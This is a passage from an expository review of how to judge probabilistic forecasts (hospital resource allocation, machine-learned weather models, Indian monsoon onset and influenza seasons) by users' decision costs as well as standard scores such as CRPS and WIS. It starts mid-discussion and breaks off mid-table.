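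These averages depend mostly on a few weeks. For the first three Mondays of December and the last three of February, when 15,000 units were plenty, the average allocation score across models was below 100. Scores were highest near the end of December and the end of January, when admissions were closest to 15,000. A single national wave therefore gave only a few real tests of how well the models could guide an allocation. It may also have favoured division by population, which would do badly if one region had a surge while the others did not.

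The models' order was fairly stable when Gerding and colleagues rescored the forecasts for 3 January with supplies from 200 to 60,000 units instead of only 15,000. The scores peaked just under 20,000 units, near the actual number of admissions. Gerding and colleagues also calculated two integrated scores, one with the most weight on supplies near 15,000 and the other with equal weight on every supply. CU-select was the best under both. USC-SI_kJalpha was third of the ten models by the original allocation score but fell to seventh when every supply counted equally.

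### An equal chance is not an equal shortage

Giving every region the same chance of having enough units can lead to very unequal shortages, even though it sounds fair. In the earlier example with 150 units, the agency sends 93 to region A and 57 to region B, which gives each an 8% chance of having enough. Both regions expect 100 patients, but on average 7 patients go without a unit in A and 44 in B. Region B gets fewer units because its need is more uncertain, so with an equal split its last units would be more likely to go unused.

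An even split of 75 units each would leave an average of 25 patients without a unit in A and 28 in B, a total of 53 instead of 51. Many officials would accept two more patients without a unit in return for a more equal division, but the allocation score would count that choice as a mistake.

Gerding and colleagues acknowledge that the score ignores fairness and counts every patient's loss as equal. They suggest that the loss could be higher in places with more vulnerable populations. The agency would then allocate resources so that the probability of a shortage multiplied by the local loss per patient is the same across regions. If a shortage were twice as harmful per patient in region B as in region A, B should have half A's probability of running short. The resulting score would still be proper, but someone would have to decide how much worse a shortage is in one place than in another.

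Officials may also want to base their decisions on evidence the public can check, especially under political pressure, and population figures are easier to check than a model's forecasts. An agency could account for this by limiting how far a division may depart from population shares, then scoring forecasts by the best division within that limit.

### A hypothetical resource

The Omicron study did not reconstruct any decision that officials made. It left the resource unspecified and assumed that each admission needs one unit, which is unrealistic for ventilators because most patients don't need one. Patients also stay in hospital for days, so the number of beds in use depends on earlier admissions as well as new ones. Gerding and colleagues suggest modelling how admissions translate into need, and think ventilators would be a good first case.

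Real agencies also allocate resources repeatedly. A ventilator that goes to Ohio this week may be unavailable to Florida next week, and an agency may hold some back until it knows more. The allocation score covers a single decision about need at one time. An agency with 100 ventilators that expects a much larger surge in two weeks could get a perfect score by sending them all out now and have none left for the surge.

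Officials usually combine a forecast with recent data, local reports and their own judgement, so a forecast with a good allocation score may still add little to what they already know. Gerding and colleagues suggest comparing the forecast's allocation with one that experts choose without it, which would measure what the forecast adds.

### Scoring forecasts after the fact

The Hub collected only 23 quantiles for each state, from 1% to 99%, but the allocation can fall at any quantile level, so the researchers had to reconstruct the full distributions. They drew a smooth curve through the quantiles and attached the tails of a bell curve. The reconstruction made little difference between the 1% and 99% quantiles. But if a forecaster believed that very high numbers were more likely than a bell curve implies, the reconstructed distribution could lead to quite a different allocation from the one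 she would have recommended.

The score is then improper. Teams couldn't exploit this in the Omicron study because they submitted their forecasts before the score existed, but a team could still be scored on an allocation that its own forecast didn't support. This was most likely in weeks when the supply far exceeded the expected need, because the allocation then depended on the upper tails of the forecasts. At K = 15,000, most of those weeks had low scores anyway. The integrated score that weighted supplies up to 60,000 units equally was more vulnerable to this problem.

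A forecast hub can make the score proper by announcing the supply and the method of reconstruction in advance. Forecasters can then choose the quantiles that lead to the allocation they consider best. But these quantiles may mislead everyone else. For example, a team could enter its preferred allocation to each state as that state's median, even if it expected far more patients. Gerding and colleagues therefore suggest that hubs collect allocations for a few specified supply levels alongside the usual quantiles, and give teams the software to calculate the allocations. The score for each allocation would be proper, and the quantiles could keep their ordinary meaning.

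Unlike Marshall and colleagues' weighted contextual interval score, which suits only past forecasts, the allocation score works best when forecasters know about it beforehand.

### Treatment but not prevention

The score also assumes that the resource doesn't affect how many people fall ill. This holds for ventilators and oxygen, which help patients who are already sick, but not for vaccines that prevent illness. If an agency sent more vaccines to a state because of a forecast surge and the vaccines worked, the state would have fewer patients than forecast. The formula would then count some of the vaccines as misallocated. Scoring such a decision would require estimating how many people would have fallen ill under a different allocation, which nobody can observe.

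## Choosing a weather model for a particular use

Gerding and colleagues' allocation score served a hypothetical agency, but weather forecasts have many real users. These users can choose from a growing number of models, because machine-learned models now beat the leading physics-based ones on most average scores. In *Sonny-ENS* (2026), a new machine-learned ensemble had a better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 96% of 570 combinations of weather variable and lead time in 2022. Its average advantage was 8.3%, and FGN, a model from Google DeepMind, did better still. A fruit grower or a health agency has to find out whether such an advantage holds for their own decision.

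### Expected and incurred costs

Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared two weather models by the costs their users would have paid. They also measured how well each model let users predict those costs. A forecast has decision calibration if the cost a user expects under it, when she takes the best action, matches the cost she then incurs. The difference is the cost gap:

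cost gap = |expected cost − incurred cost|

In the example of the ministry with the spare ward, model A gave a 5% chance of an overflow in 80 months, and the ministry left the ward closed each time. It expected to lose 5% of €10 million each month, or €40 million in total, and the four overflows cost exactly that. If model A had said 2% instead, the ministry would have made the same decisions and paid the same €40 million, but it would have expected to pay only €16 million. Relative economic value would be the same in both cases because it depends only on incurred costs, but the underestimate would matter to a ministry that has to set a budget.

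But a forecast with a small gap isn't necessarily useful. Models A and B were both perfectly calibrated, so neither had a gap over the 100 months, but the ministry paid much less with B. Raeth and Ludwig therefore look for forecasts with both a small gap and low incurred costs.

They calculated the gap separately for each forecast and averaged the results, so that errors in opposite directions couldn't cancel out. Like the absolute error, this version of the gap can reward overconfidence. In a month with a 5% forecast, the ministry expects to lose €0.5 million but actually loses either nothing or €10 million, so even a perfect forecast has a gap every month. Over the 80 months, the average gap is €0.95 million. If model A had wrongly forecast 0%, the average would have been €0.5 million. Incurred costs are a proper score and don't reward overconfidence, so they are the better evidence.

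### Frost, heat and wind power in Europe

The two models were ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learned model trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Each supplied 50-member forecasts for 2021, up to 15 days ahead, on a grid with points about 165 km apart from north to south. Raeth and Ludwig simulated users who always took the action that was best according to the forecast.

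In the frost task, a grower decides whether to protect her plants. They die at or below a certain temperature and are safe 3°C or more above it, and in between the damage falls steadily as the temperature rises. Suppose losing the whole crop costs her 7 units, and protecting it when there is no danger costs 3. If 20 of the 50 ensemble members are below the lethal temperature and the other 30 are in the safe range, she expects to lose 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 without protection and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 with it, so she should protect. Her cost-loss ratio is 0.3. Raeth and Ludwig varied this ratio to represent cheap or expensive protection, and moved the lethal temperature between −4°C and 4°C to represent hardy or delicate crops.

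The heat task has the same form. A public agency decides whether to protect vulnerable people, and the harm is greatest at a temperature between 30°C and 38°C.

In the wind task, the operator of an offshore wind farm promises to deliver one of ten levels of power or switches the turbines off. She earns more for promising more power but pays a penalty for any shortfall. Raeth and Ludwig converted forecast wind speeds into power with a standard curve, in which output starts at 3 metres per second, reaches its maximum at 13 and drops to zero at 23.

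The table gives the largest differences they found in the users' incurred costs.

| Decision | CRPS of the two models | Costs with ArchesWeatherGen compared with ECMWF's ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Frost protection, 15 days ahead | Similar | Up to 15% lower for hardy crops, up to 11% higher for delicate ones |
| Heat protection, 10 days ahead | Similar | Up to 9% lower at high temperature thresholds |
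| Wind power | Similar, except one day ahead | Slightly lower |

The CRPS adds up errors over all temperatures, so a model's advantage at one temperature can cancel out its disadvantage at another. A grower depends on only a small part of the forecast distribution, and that part is different for plants that die at −4°C than for plants that die at 4°C. It also depends on the cost-loss ratio. If protection is cheap relative to the potential loss, the grower acts even when most of the ensemble is in the safe range, so she relies on the coldest members.

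One model might have been too warm or too cold, which would help some growers and harm others. Raeth and Ludwig think this is unlikely to be the main reason for the differences. The calibration histograms showed no consistent bias 10 to 15 days ahead, and the differences persisted when a missed frost cost the same as unnecessary protection.

The better model for heat also depended on location. ArchesWeatherGen did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe, especially at high thresholds. At a threshold of 36°C, many places in central Europe were never hot enough for either model's forecasts to trigger protection, so the costs there were identical.

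For wind power, the operator's decision may explain why the costs were so close. If she earns one unit for each unit of power she promises and pays two, three or four for each unit she fails to deliver, her best promise is roughly the 50%, 33% or 25% quantile of her forecast output. Over a year of calm and windy days, these promises cover the whole range of output. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that such decisions lead to rankings similar to those of the CRPS because errors matter about equally across that range. Even so, ECMWF's ensemble had the better CRPS one day ahead, when most wind power is sold, while ArchesWeatherGen led to slightly lower costs. ECMWF's forecasts slightly overestimated the wind at that lead time, which would have led the operator to promise too much.

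### Doubts about the European comparison

The percentages for frost and heat are the largest differences among many simulated tasks in a single year, so some of them may be due to chance. They also come from forecasts 10 or 15 days ahead, whereas a grower who covers her plants overnight acts on the next day's forecast.

Raeth and Ludwig invented the costs. They looked for weather decisions already expressed as cost functions but found none, perhaps because companies and governments keep such figures secret. Changing the width of the 3°C damage zone made little difference to their results.

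The frost task also uses the temperature at midnight UTC, not the lowest temperature of the night, and the heat task uses the temperature at noon. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues, 2026) explains why readings at fixed times mislead users. The lowest of a few readings can never be below the true minimum and is usually above it. If the temperature is 2°C at midnight, −1°C at four and 1°C at six, a perfect forecast for midnight and six would still miss the frost. The paper's model, GEM-2, predicts the daily minimum and maximum directly. Rauba and colleagues work with the forecasting company Salient.

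The most serious doubt is about which data to treat as the true weather. Raeth and Ludwig judged ArchesWeatherGen against ERA5, and ECMWF's ensemble against ECMWF's own analysis, its estimate of the state of the atmosphere at the start of each forecast. This is common practice, but it means they judged each model against the reference closest to it. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, judged both models for 2022 against each reference in turn. Two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen's CRPS for temperature over land was better than that of ECMWF's ensemble against ERA5, but 58% worse against ECMWF's analysis. The choice of reference probably matters less 10 or 15 days ahead, when forecast errors are larger, but the frost costs differed by only 11% to 15%, so even a smaller effect could change the comparison.

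The study is therefore good evidence that the better model can depend on the user's threshold, but weak evidence about which model a particular grower should use.

### Training a model on the CRPS

Developers now use the CRPS to build weather models as well as to judge them. Training a machine-learned model means adjusting its millions of parameters to lower a loss function. For FGN, GEM-2, Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 and the ensemble version of ECMWF's own machine-learned model, the AIFS, this loss is a form of the CRPS. ArchesWeatherGen and GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, learn a whole distribution by other methods.

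Most of these developers use the "fair" CRPS, which corrects for the size of the ensemble. The ordinary CRPS is worse for a small ensemble than for a large one from the same model. The fair version leaves out each member's pairing with itself when averaging the distances between members. For the ensemble of 90, 100 and 120 admissions, this raises the average distance from 13.33 to 20, so the score for an outcome of 110 falls from 6.67 to 3.33. This is the right correction for comparing models, but users still receive a small ensemble. With 50 members, a user who estimates probabilities by counting members can't get a value between 0 and 2%, which matters if her cost-loss ratio is 0.01.

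No model learns the true distribution of the weather, so the training score affects which errors remain. The CRPS favours a population of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that their model inherits "an implicit utility class" from its scoring rule, and they suggest that developers could train future models on explicit cost-loss ratios.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four machine-learned ensembles on temperatures and winds beyond the local records for 1979 to 2021. Two of the four, U-Cast and Google's WeatherNext 2, were trained on the CRPS. Two days ahead, with ERA5 as the truth, all four beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on a CRPS that counted only thresholds beyond the record. Their scores were 18% to 34% better for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold.

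About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain at the heat-record threshold came from occasions when no record fell, because it assigned lower probabilities to records that never happened. Its score on the occasions when a record did fall hardly changed. This helps a user for whom false alarms are expensive, but does little for a city that can protect itself cheaply and would lose a lot in a missed heatwave. For cold far beyond the record, the models' gains came from the records that did occur.

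The overall ranking was also a poor guide to extreme winds. ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast had a wind CRPS almost 20% worse than that of ECMWF's ensemble at a two-day lead time, but both scored better than it on record winds. Van Velthoven and colleagues warn that their results don't establish a forecast's value for any particular decision. The most extreme heat threshold had only 28 cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwave.

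Evidence on relative economic value is also mixed. Rauba and colleagues compared GEM-2 with FGN and ECMWF's ensemble for users with different cost-loss ratios. GEM-2 had the highest value for short-range temperature forecasts and for daily maximum temperature at most lead times. FGN was better for wind and rain one to two weeks ahead. All the models had difficulty providing value to users with ratios below 0.01 when the event was extreme rain or wind. Salient was testing its own product, GEM-2, and compared it with other machine-learned models over only four months of 2025.

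Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, turned Aardvark, a model that produces a single forecast directly from raw observations, into an ensemble and refined it with the fair CRPS. Ten days ahead, the greatest relative value any user could get from forecasts of unusually high or low values rose from 0.07 to 0.32. Any reasonable ensemble would probably bring much of this gain, as ECMWF's did for rain forecasts. The new ensemble's CRPS was still 71% worse than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble one day ahead, and 9% to 17% worse by day ten.

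### Correcting and combining models

Raeth and Ludwig propose training a model on the cost function of the decision itself. The resulting score would be proper, but it would be hard to train on when the user has only a few possible actions. Her cost changes only when the forecast changes her action, so a small improvement in the forecast usually leaves the cost the same and provides no gradient for training. Developers would need a smoother substitute. The model would also be tailored to one user, while a national weather service has thousands.

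A buyer who intends to correct forecasts locally should compare models after correction, because correction can greatly reduce the difference between them. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) compared the AI-based AIFS ensemble with ECMWF's physics-based one at 9,246 weather stations from July to November 2025. The physics-based ensemble's raw wind forecasts were much better at every lead time. They then used past errors at the stations to correct the bias and spread of both ensembles. This greatly reduced the difference, which remained significant mostly at short lead times. The AIFS runs ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy, which could settle the choice if the corrected forecasts are almost equally good.

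A buyer may not have to choose one model. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, combined the AIFS ensemble with the British Met Office's high-resolution physics-based ensemble to forecast temperatures at British sites. The Met Office's ensemble was better than the AIFS at every lead time up to four days, and the AIFS was better at five days. A blend that gave 80% of the weight to the better model at each lead time beat both throughout, with a better CRPS and better Brier scores for cold, average and mild temperatures.

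Blending helps most when the models make different errors. The AIFS and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble made similar ones, and blending them worked less well than blending either with the Met Office's ensemble. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues chose which model to give the 80% weight using scores from the same months on which they tested the blend, so an operational blend might do slightly worse. Better Brier scores also don't show that every user would benefit.

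### When will the monsoon arrive?

Indian farmers who depend on rain need to know when the monsoon will reach their area. They can lose the crop if they sow after an early shower and a dry spell follows, but waiting too long shortens the growing season. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, tested weather models' predictions of the monsoon's arrival for India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare.

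Masiwal and colleagues first defined the start of the monsoon. An existing agronomic index puts it at the first five-day wet spell that brings as much rain as a typical local wet spell, provided that no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. Predicting this five days ahead requires forecasting the next 35 days of weather, which no model can do well. The team therefore dropped the dry-spell condition and counted only wet spells after 2 June, the median date on which the monsoon reaches Kerala, at India's southern tip. This removed about 74% of the false starts, but the new definition cannot identify a monsoon that arrives early.

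The remaining false starts can ruin a farmer who sows on the forecast date. A model gets full credit for predicting them, so a good score on this index doesn't guarantee good advice. The programme reduced the risk by leaving out areas where dry spells often follow the first rains.

Masiwal and colleagues then scored forecasts as farmers would have received them. Many studies start their forecasts a fixed number of days before a known event, which leaves no opportunity for false alarms. Here, the forecasts started twice a week from early May until the monsoon arrived. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead, a predicted date was correct if it was within three days of the actual one. The main measures were:

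- the average error in days
- the false alarm rate, which is the number of wrong predictions of an onset divided by that number plus the number of correct predictions of no onset
- the miss rate, which is the share of onsets in the forecast period for which the model predicted none.

The benchmark was the monsoon's average arrival date in each area from 1901 to 2024. The actual dates came from rain gauges, not ERA5.

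The test covered six machine-learned models and ECMWF's physics-based one. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead in central India's main monsoon zone, most of them predicted the onset date about two days more accurately than the historical average did. At longer lead times, most were about as good as the average or worse, though some were useful for up to three weeks. No model was best on every measure and in every region. Over a 30-day period, for example, ECMWF's ensemble had a better Brier skill score than NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physics with machine learning, but it was worse than both NeuralGCM and the historical record at separating periods with an onset from those without.

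The scores are uncertain because each year has only one monsoon. Machine-learned models need little enough computation to run for past decades, so Masiwal and colleagues added the years 1965 to 1978, before most of the models' training data begin. The models looked better over the longer period, partly because the benchmark, the historical average, was about a day less accurate over that period. A model's skill can therefore rise or fall because the benchmark changed.

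The best choice also depends on how much a farmer loses from each kind of error. Suppose two models each make 100 forecasts, 40 of them for periods in which the monsoon arrives. Model X has a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 30%, so it gives 3 false alarms and 12 misses. Model Y has rates of 15% and 10%, so it gives 9 false alarms and 4 misses. A farmer who loses ₹2,000 of seed after a false alarm and ₹500 of income after a miss would lose ₹12,000 with X and ₹20,000 with Y. If a false alarm cost her ₹500 and a miss ₹1,000, she would lose ₹13,500 with X and ₹8,500 with Y. Masiwal and colleagues didn't combine the two rates into a single cost, though they note that farmers without savings might care most about false alarms.

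The choice for 2025 fell on NeuralGCM and the single-forecast version of the AIFS, and the reasons were partly practical:

| Model | Why the programme did not use it |
|---|---|
| FuXi-S2S | Nobody outside its developers could run it in real time |
| GraphCast | It had too little skill several weeks ahead |
| FuXi | In some years it missed the onset completely |
| GenCast | It needed about 100 times as much computing, so the team could not test it on enough years |

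The programme combined the two models with historical rainfall statistics and sent the resulting probabilities by text message to about 38 million farmers. The season was unusual because the monsoon reached southern India very early and then stalled for more than two weeks. Both models predicted the pause in their forecasts from 20 May. The table shows how each model did on its own in the main monsoon zone.

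| Forecast period | Measure | Historical average | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 days | Average error | 6 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| 1–15 days | False alarm rate | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| 1–15 days | Miss rate | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
| 16–30 days | Average error | 6 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| 16–30 days | False alarm rate | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |
| 16–30 days | Miss rate | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |

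Both models were clearly better than the historical average up to 15 days ahead. For the following two weeks, the AIFS was worse on all three measures, and NeuralGCM gave slightly more false alarms. These results cover one season and describe the separate models, not the combined forecast that farmers received. They do not show whether farmers sowed at better times or earned more. But the programme chose its models by their ability to predict an event that matters to farmers, which a global CRPS would not have measured.

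### A good rainfall score and too few dry days

Most agricultural ministries have no such research team. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (Aitken, Tippett and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical minister who wants to help farmers choose dry days for the harvest. He picks a leading global model because it has a low root mean squared error for rainfall in his country. He doesn't know that the model often predicts a little drizzle on days that turn out dry. It forecasts more than twice as many wet days as occur, so farmers who follow it see few chances to harvest. Several leading machine-learned models have this fault.

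A small example shows why the score doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose a month has 20 dry days and 10 days with 10 mm of rain. Model D is exactly right except that it predicts 1 mm on 12 of the dry days. Model E gets every dry day right but is wrong by 4 mm on every wet day.

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.6 mm | 2.3 mm |
| Mean absolute error | 0.4 mm | 1.3 mm |
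| Wet days forecast (10 occurred) | 22 | 10 |
| Dry days a farmer could use (20 occurred) | 8 | 20 |

The CRPS would not help, because it equals the absolute error for single-number forecasts. The Brier score for "any rain today" would help, since it is 0.4 for model D and 0 for model E. An all-purpose score can therefore work well if the evaluator applies it to the event that matters. The ministry could also correct model D by treating any forecast below 2 mm as dry, which would make D the better model for both purposes.

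### What a public buyer should ask for

Aitken and colleagues fear that buyers who can't tell good forecasts from bad ones will choose the cheapest. Good forecasters would then have no reason to spend money on quality. The researchers compare this with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which sellers of good used cars leave the market because buyers can't tell which cars are good. They propose standards that forecasters would have to meet before a government sends their forecasts to farmers. They present these standards as a first draft for wider discussion. Several of them also worked on the Indian programme.

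The table gives some claims that can mislead a buyer, mostly from their examples.

| Seller's claim | Possible problem | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicted the last three floods | It also predicted seven that never came | Results for every forecast on a regular schedule |
| It beats historical averages by 30% | A free model beats them by 45% | A comparison with free models, after local correction |
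| It did well on data from 2021 to 2025 | The developers chose its inputs by how well they worked in those years | An account of every use of the test years |
| It gives forecasts for individual farms | Nobody has measurements detailed enough to check them | The name and known errors of the dataset that serves as the truth |

Before asking for any of this, the buyer should name the decision, the people who will take it and how far ahead they must act, so that sellers can test their forecasts on the relevant event at that lead time. If farmers will receive a text message saying "sow now", the test should cover the message and the rule that triggers it, because good probabilities can become poor advice when reduced to one sentence. The buyer should also check that a slight change in the event's definition doesn't reverse the result. A model that correctly predicts 5.1 mm of rain, just above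 the 5 mm limit for a dry spell, may score perfectly and still be no use to a farmer whose crop needs much more.

A score built for one decision gives the seller more freedom to choose how its model is tested. A company could try several thresholds, regions and lead times and report the combination in which its model wins. Aitken and colleagues therefore want forecasters to fix the target in advance and to report standard scores that no seller designed, such as the Brier score and the CRPS, alongside any special ones. If the definition changes later, forecasters should report results for both versions.

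Machine-learned models need extra care over test data. A model trained on global data up to 2022 has already learned from every country's weather up to that year, so those years aren't new to it, even if the test uses a new country or different rain gauges. The Indian benchmark had this problem because the AIFS training data ran to 2022, which covers most of the main test period from 2019 to 2024. The earlier years and the 2025 season provided cleaner tests. If AI agents helped build the model, Aitken and colleagues want a person to be able to certify that the agents didn't use the test data.

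Buyers can also use public tests such as *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026), which provides cases of heatwaves, freezes, severe storms, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain) from 2020 to 2024, with separate measures for each. The heatwave measures cover the daily minimum temperature as well as the maximum, because hot nights prevent people from cooling down and can cause more deaths. For some hazards, the test includes less extreme cases so that a model can't do well just by predicting disasters. So far, it covers only single forecasts without probabilities, and its measures don't include costs. It can help a health agency rule out models that handle heatwaves badly, but it can't determine when the agency should issue a warning.

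Finally, a buyer should ask for an archive of past forecasts with every ensemble member. Van Velthoven and colleagues also recommend that developers publish such archives. A company that doesn't want to reveal its forecasts immediately can deposit them with a third party, or publish a digital fingerprint that later proves it hasn't changed them. With the ensemble members and the observed weather, an agency can calculate the cost of any decision, draw a Murphy diagram for its users, and repeat the comparison if its costs change.

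## When costs are unknown, disputed or different for each user

An agency can use an archive of past forecasts to calculate what a decision would have cost only if it can put figures on its costs. Many agencies can't, and others would rather not publish the figures. There is therefore a strong case for standard scores such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the weighted interval score (WIS), which need no information about users and which every evaluator calculates in the same way. One forecast serves many users, few of whom have written down a loss function, and a public agency that wrote one would have to put a price on illness and death. An evaluator who chooses the loss function after seeing the results can pick one that favours a preferred model. A score tied to one decision also uses only a small part of each forecast, so it needs more data to tell a good forecaster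 from a lucky one.

### Users whose costs nobody knows

ECMWF defends its use of the CRPS partly because it serves so many users. A shared score also lets researchers compare results across studies, which a team could not do if it reported only its local ministry's losses. *EpiFlow* (2026), which presents a method for forecasting disease from wastewater, describes the WIS as the "de facto standard" in epidemic forecasting.

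Evidence on users' costs is also poor. A review by GFDRR, the World Bank's disaster risk facility, covers 175 journal articles and 15 policy reports on the economic benefits of weather forecasts. Their estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, even within a single subsector. Most of the studies used theoretical models and did not observe what users gained.

An evaluator who doesn't know users' costs can still plot a forecast's relative economic value against the cost-loss ratio. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* plots this for forecasts of unusually high or low values of several weather variables. One day ahead, the paper's single forecast had value only for users with ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while its ensemble had value for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89. *GenCast* (2023) focuses on ratios from about 0.01 to 0.2 for severe weather, because these ratios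 are more typical in practice. A user who knows only that her ratio is in that range can see that she should prefer the ensemble.

These curves can overstate a forecast's value, however. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, warn that the usual curve shows the value each user would have got from the probability threshold that worked best in hindsight, which no real user could have known. A fairer curve assumes that each user acts when the probability exceeds her own cost-loss ratio.

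Some users face many decisions with different costs. In *A Set of New Tools to Measure the Effective Value*, Le Gal La Salle, David and Lauret (2025) propose recording the ratio and the stakes of each past decision and using them to weight the quantile scores. For example, the ministry might pay €1,000 for an extra bed in eight months of the year and €5,000 in the other four, when it has to hire agency nurses. If a missing bed always costs €20,000, the 95% quantile gets two-thirds of the weight and the 75% quantile gets one-third. Le Gal La Salle and colleagues assume that the user knows her costs in advance, but acknowledge that in practice she may have to forecast them too.

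Users can also calculate the value of forecasts themselves. A demonstration site from NCAR, the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, lets them enter their own cost table and compare the value of several weather models at different lead times. A company with the same forecasts could do this on its own computers without revealing its costs.

### Putting a price on lives

Gerlee and colleagues list the costs and losses a health agency would have to add up before an influenza season. The costs of preparing include advertising, extra vaccine doses and the staff to give them. The losses from a severe season include hospital bills, sick leave, and short- and long-term harm to patients' health. They think officials can't determine an exact cost-loss ratio but could estimate a range, using methods from health economics to convert lost health into money.

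Officials can also estimate a range for the ratio of cost to loss without putting a price on a life, because the cost-loss model needs only that ratio. If a ministry would open its spare ward at a 10% risk of an overflow but not at 5%, it is treating an overflow as 10 to 20 times as bad as the cost of opening the ward. The ministry can ask its experts directly for the lowest risk at which they would open it.

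An all-purpose score also has relative costs built in. The median term of the weighted interval score (WIS) counts an empty bed and a patient without a bed as equally bad. Officials who choose a model by its WIS adopt that valuation, and those for the other quantiles, without having debated them.

Gerlee and colleagues connect this with what philosophers call inductive risk, the risk of harm when a decision maker accepts a wrong conclusion. They argue that this risk should guide the evaluation when people can estimate or broadly agree on the costs and one kind of error is worse than the other.

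Disagreement about costs matters only if it changes which forecast is better. Suppose one party in parliament thinks an overflow is six times as bad as the cost of a spare ward, and another thinks it is 20 times as bad. Of the two models that predicted the ministry's 20 overflows in 100 months, model B led to lower expenses at both ratios and at every ratio between them. The parties could therefore agree on the model while still disagreeing about the value of health.

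### Choosing the loss after seeing the results

A salesperson for storm forecast A could truthfully present the market trader's costs, and one for forecast B the farmer's. Fissler and Ziegel therefore recommend choosing the score before anyone looks at the data and telling the forecasters what it is. They add that a decision maker who knows her economic costs should use them as the score.

Evaluators can make the same kind of choice among standard scores. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, for example, taking logarithms before scoring changed the ranking of COVID-19 models, so an evaluator who wanted a particular winner could have chosen the scale after seeing both rankings. A forecast hub could guard against both kinds of choice by publishing the event, the range of cost-loss ratios and the benchmark before the season starts, and by reporting the WIS as well.

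To do that, the hub must know which decision the forecasts are for. *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, a study covering several countries, found that forecasts were most useful when they supported yes/no choices or choices between scenarios. It recommends that governments clarify during preparedness planning which decisions they expect forecasts to inform.

### A single threshold uses little of the data

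The hardest objection to answer is that decision-specific scores can need more data. Suppose admissions follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 12.2. One forecaster reports this distribution, and a rival puts the mean at 106. With the log score, an evaluator needs about 45 independent outcomes to have a 95% chance of ranking the correct forecaster first. With the quantile score at 95%, which measures the ministry's regret from preparing too many or too few beds, she needs roughly 170. Most outcomes are far below both forecasters' 95% quantiles, and each time the rival's forecast costs the ministry the same few thousand euros more. Only the rare high outcomes show whether the additional beds were worth the money.

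Yes/no decisions can be even less informative, because they help compare two forecasts only when the forecasts lead to different actions. Models A and B led the ministry to different actions in 20 of 100 months, and the wards overflowed in four of those 20. In a test of only 25 months, the actions might differ in five. If the risk of overflow in each of those five months is 20%, there is a 33% chance of no overflow in any of them. Model A would then look cheaper, although the ministry does better with B in the long run.

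Model A has a slightly better Brier score but is the wrong model for this ministry, so more data would only make an evaluator who relied on the Brier score more confident in the wrong choice. Standard scores use data more efficiently than decision-specific scores, but they don't measure how well a model serves a particular decision. An evaluator who reports both kinds of score can see whether they agree. If they do, the standard score adds the statistical support that the decision-specific score lacks. If they disagree, she should check whether the gap between the models' decision-specific scores is larger than chance would produce, and collect more cases if it isn't.

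### Influenza forecasts and one severe season

Gerlee and colleagues tested a decision-specific score on forecasts from FluSight. In their model, officials decide early in the season whether to pay for vaccination campaigns and extra vaccination capacity. A season counts as severe if more than 6.6% of outpatient visits in the peak week are for influenza-like illness. The officials consult a forecast in the first week that such visits rise above the CDC's seasonal baseline, and they prepare if its probability of a severe season exceeds their cost-loss ratio.

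The benchmark was a group of officials who put the probability at 32% every year, based on historical frequency. Gerlee and colleagues plotted each model's relative economic value, which they call the value score, against C/L. They had no estimate of the real ratio, so they also averaged the value over all ratios from 0.05 to 0.95. The table compares these averages with the models' ranks in FluSight's original evaluation, which used a modified log score.

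| Model | Average value | Place by log score |
|---|---|---|
| CU-BMA | 0.47 | 6 |
| ReichLab-KDE | 0.06 | 7 |
| Delphi-Density1 | −0.10 | 2 |
| Delphi-Density2 | −0.10 | 1 |
| LANL-DBM | −0.18 | 3 |
| ReichLab-KCDE | −0.24 | 4 |
| CU-EAKFC-SIRS | −2.60 | 5 |

CU-BMA had by far the highest average value but was second to last by the log score. ReichLab-KDE, which ignores all data from the current season, came second by value and last by the log score. Gerlee and colleagues conclude that there is no simple relationship between the two measures. But the other five models rank in the same order by both measures, apart from the tie between the two Delphi models.

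The two rankings also differ because the log scores covered other seasonal targets, such as the weeks in which the season would start and peak, while the value score depends only on whether the peak exceeds 6.6%. For that event, CU-BMA also does better than the benchmark on an all-purpose score, with a Brier score of 0.052 against 0.154 for a constant forecast of 32%.

The value curves are more useful than the averages. Every model except CU-EAKFC-SIRS had positive value at some ratios. CU-BMA was better than Delphi-Density1 and the FluSight ensemble at all ratios below 0.6, so officials who knew only that preparing cost less than half as much as an unmitigated severe season could have chosen it over those two.

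The evidence behind this advice is thin, as CU-BMA's forecasts show. Gerlee and colleagues left out the 2011–12 season because visits never rose above the CDC's baseline.

| Season began in | CU-BMA's probability of a severe season | Severe? |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2.0% | No |
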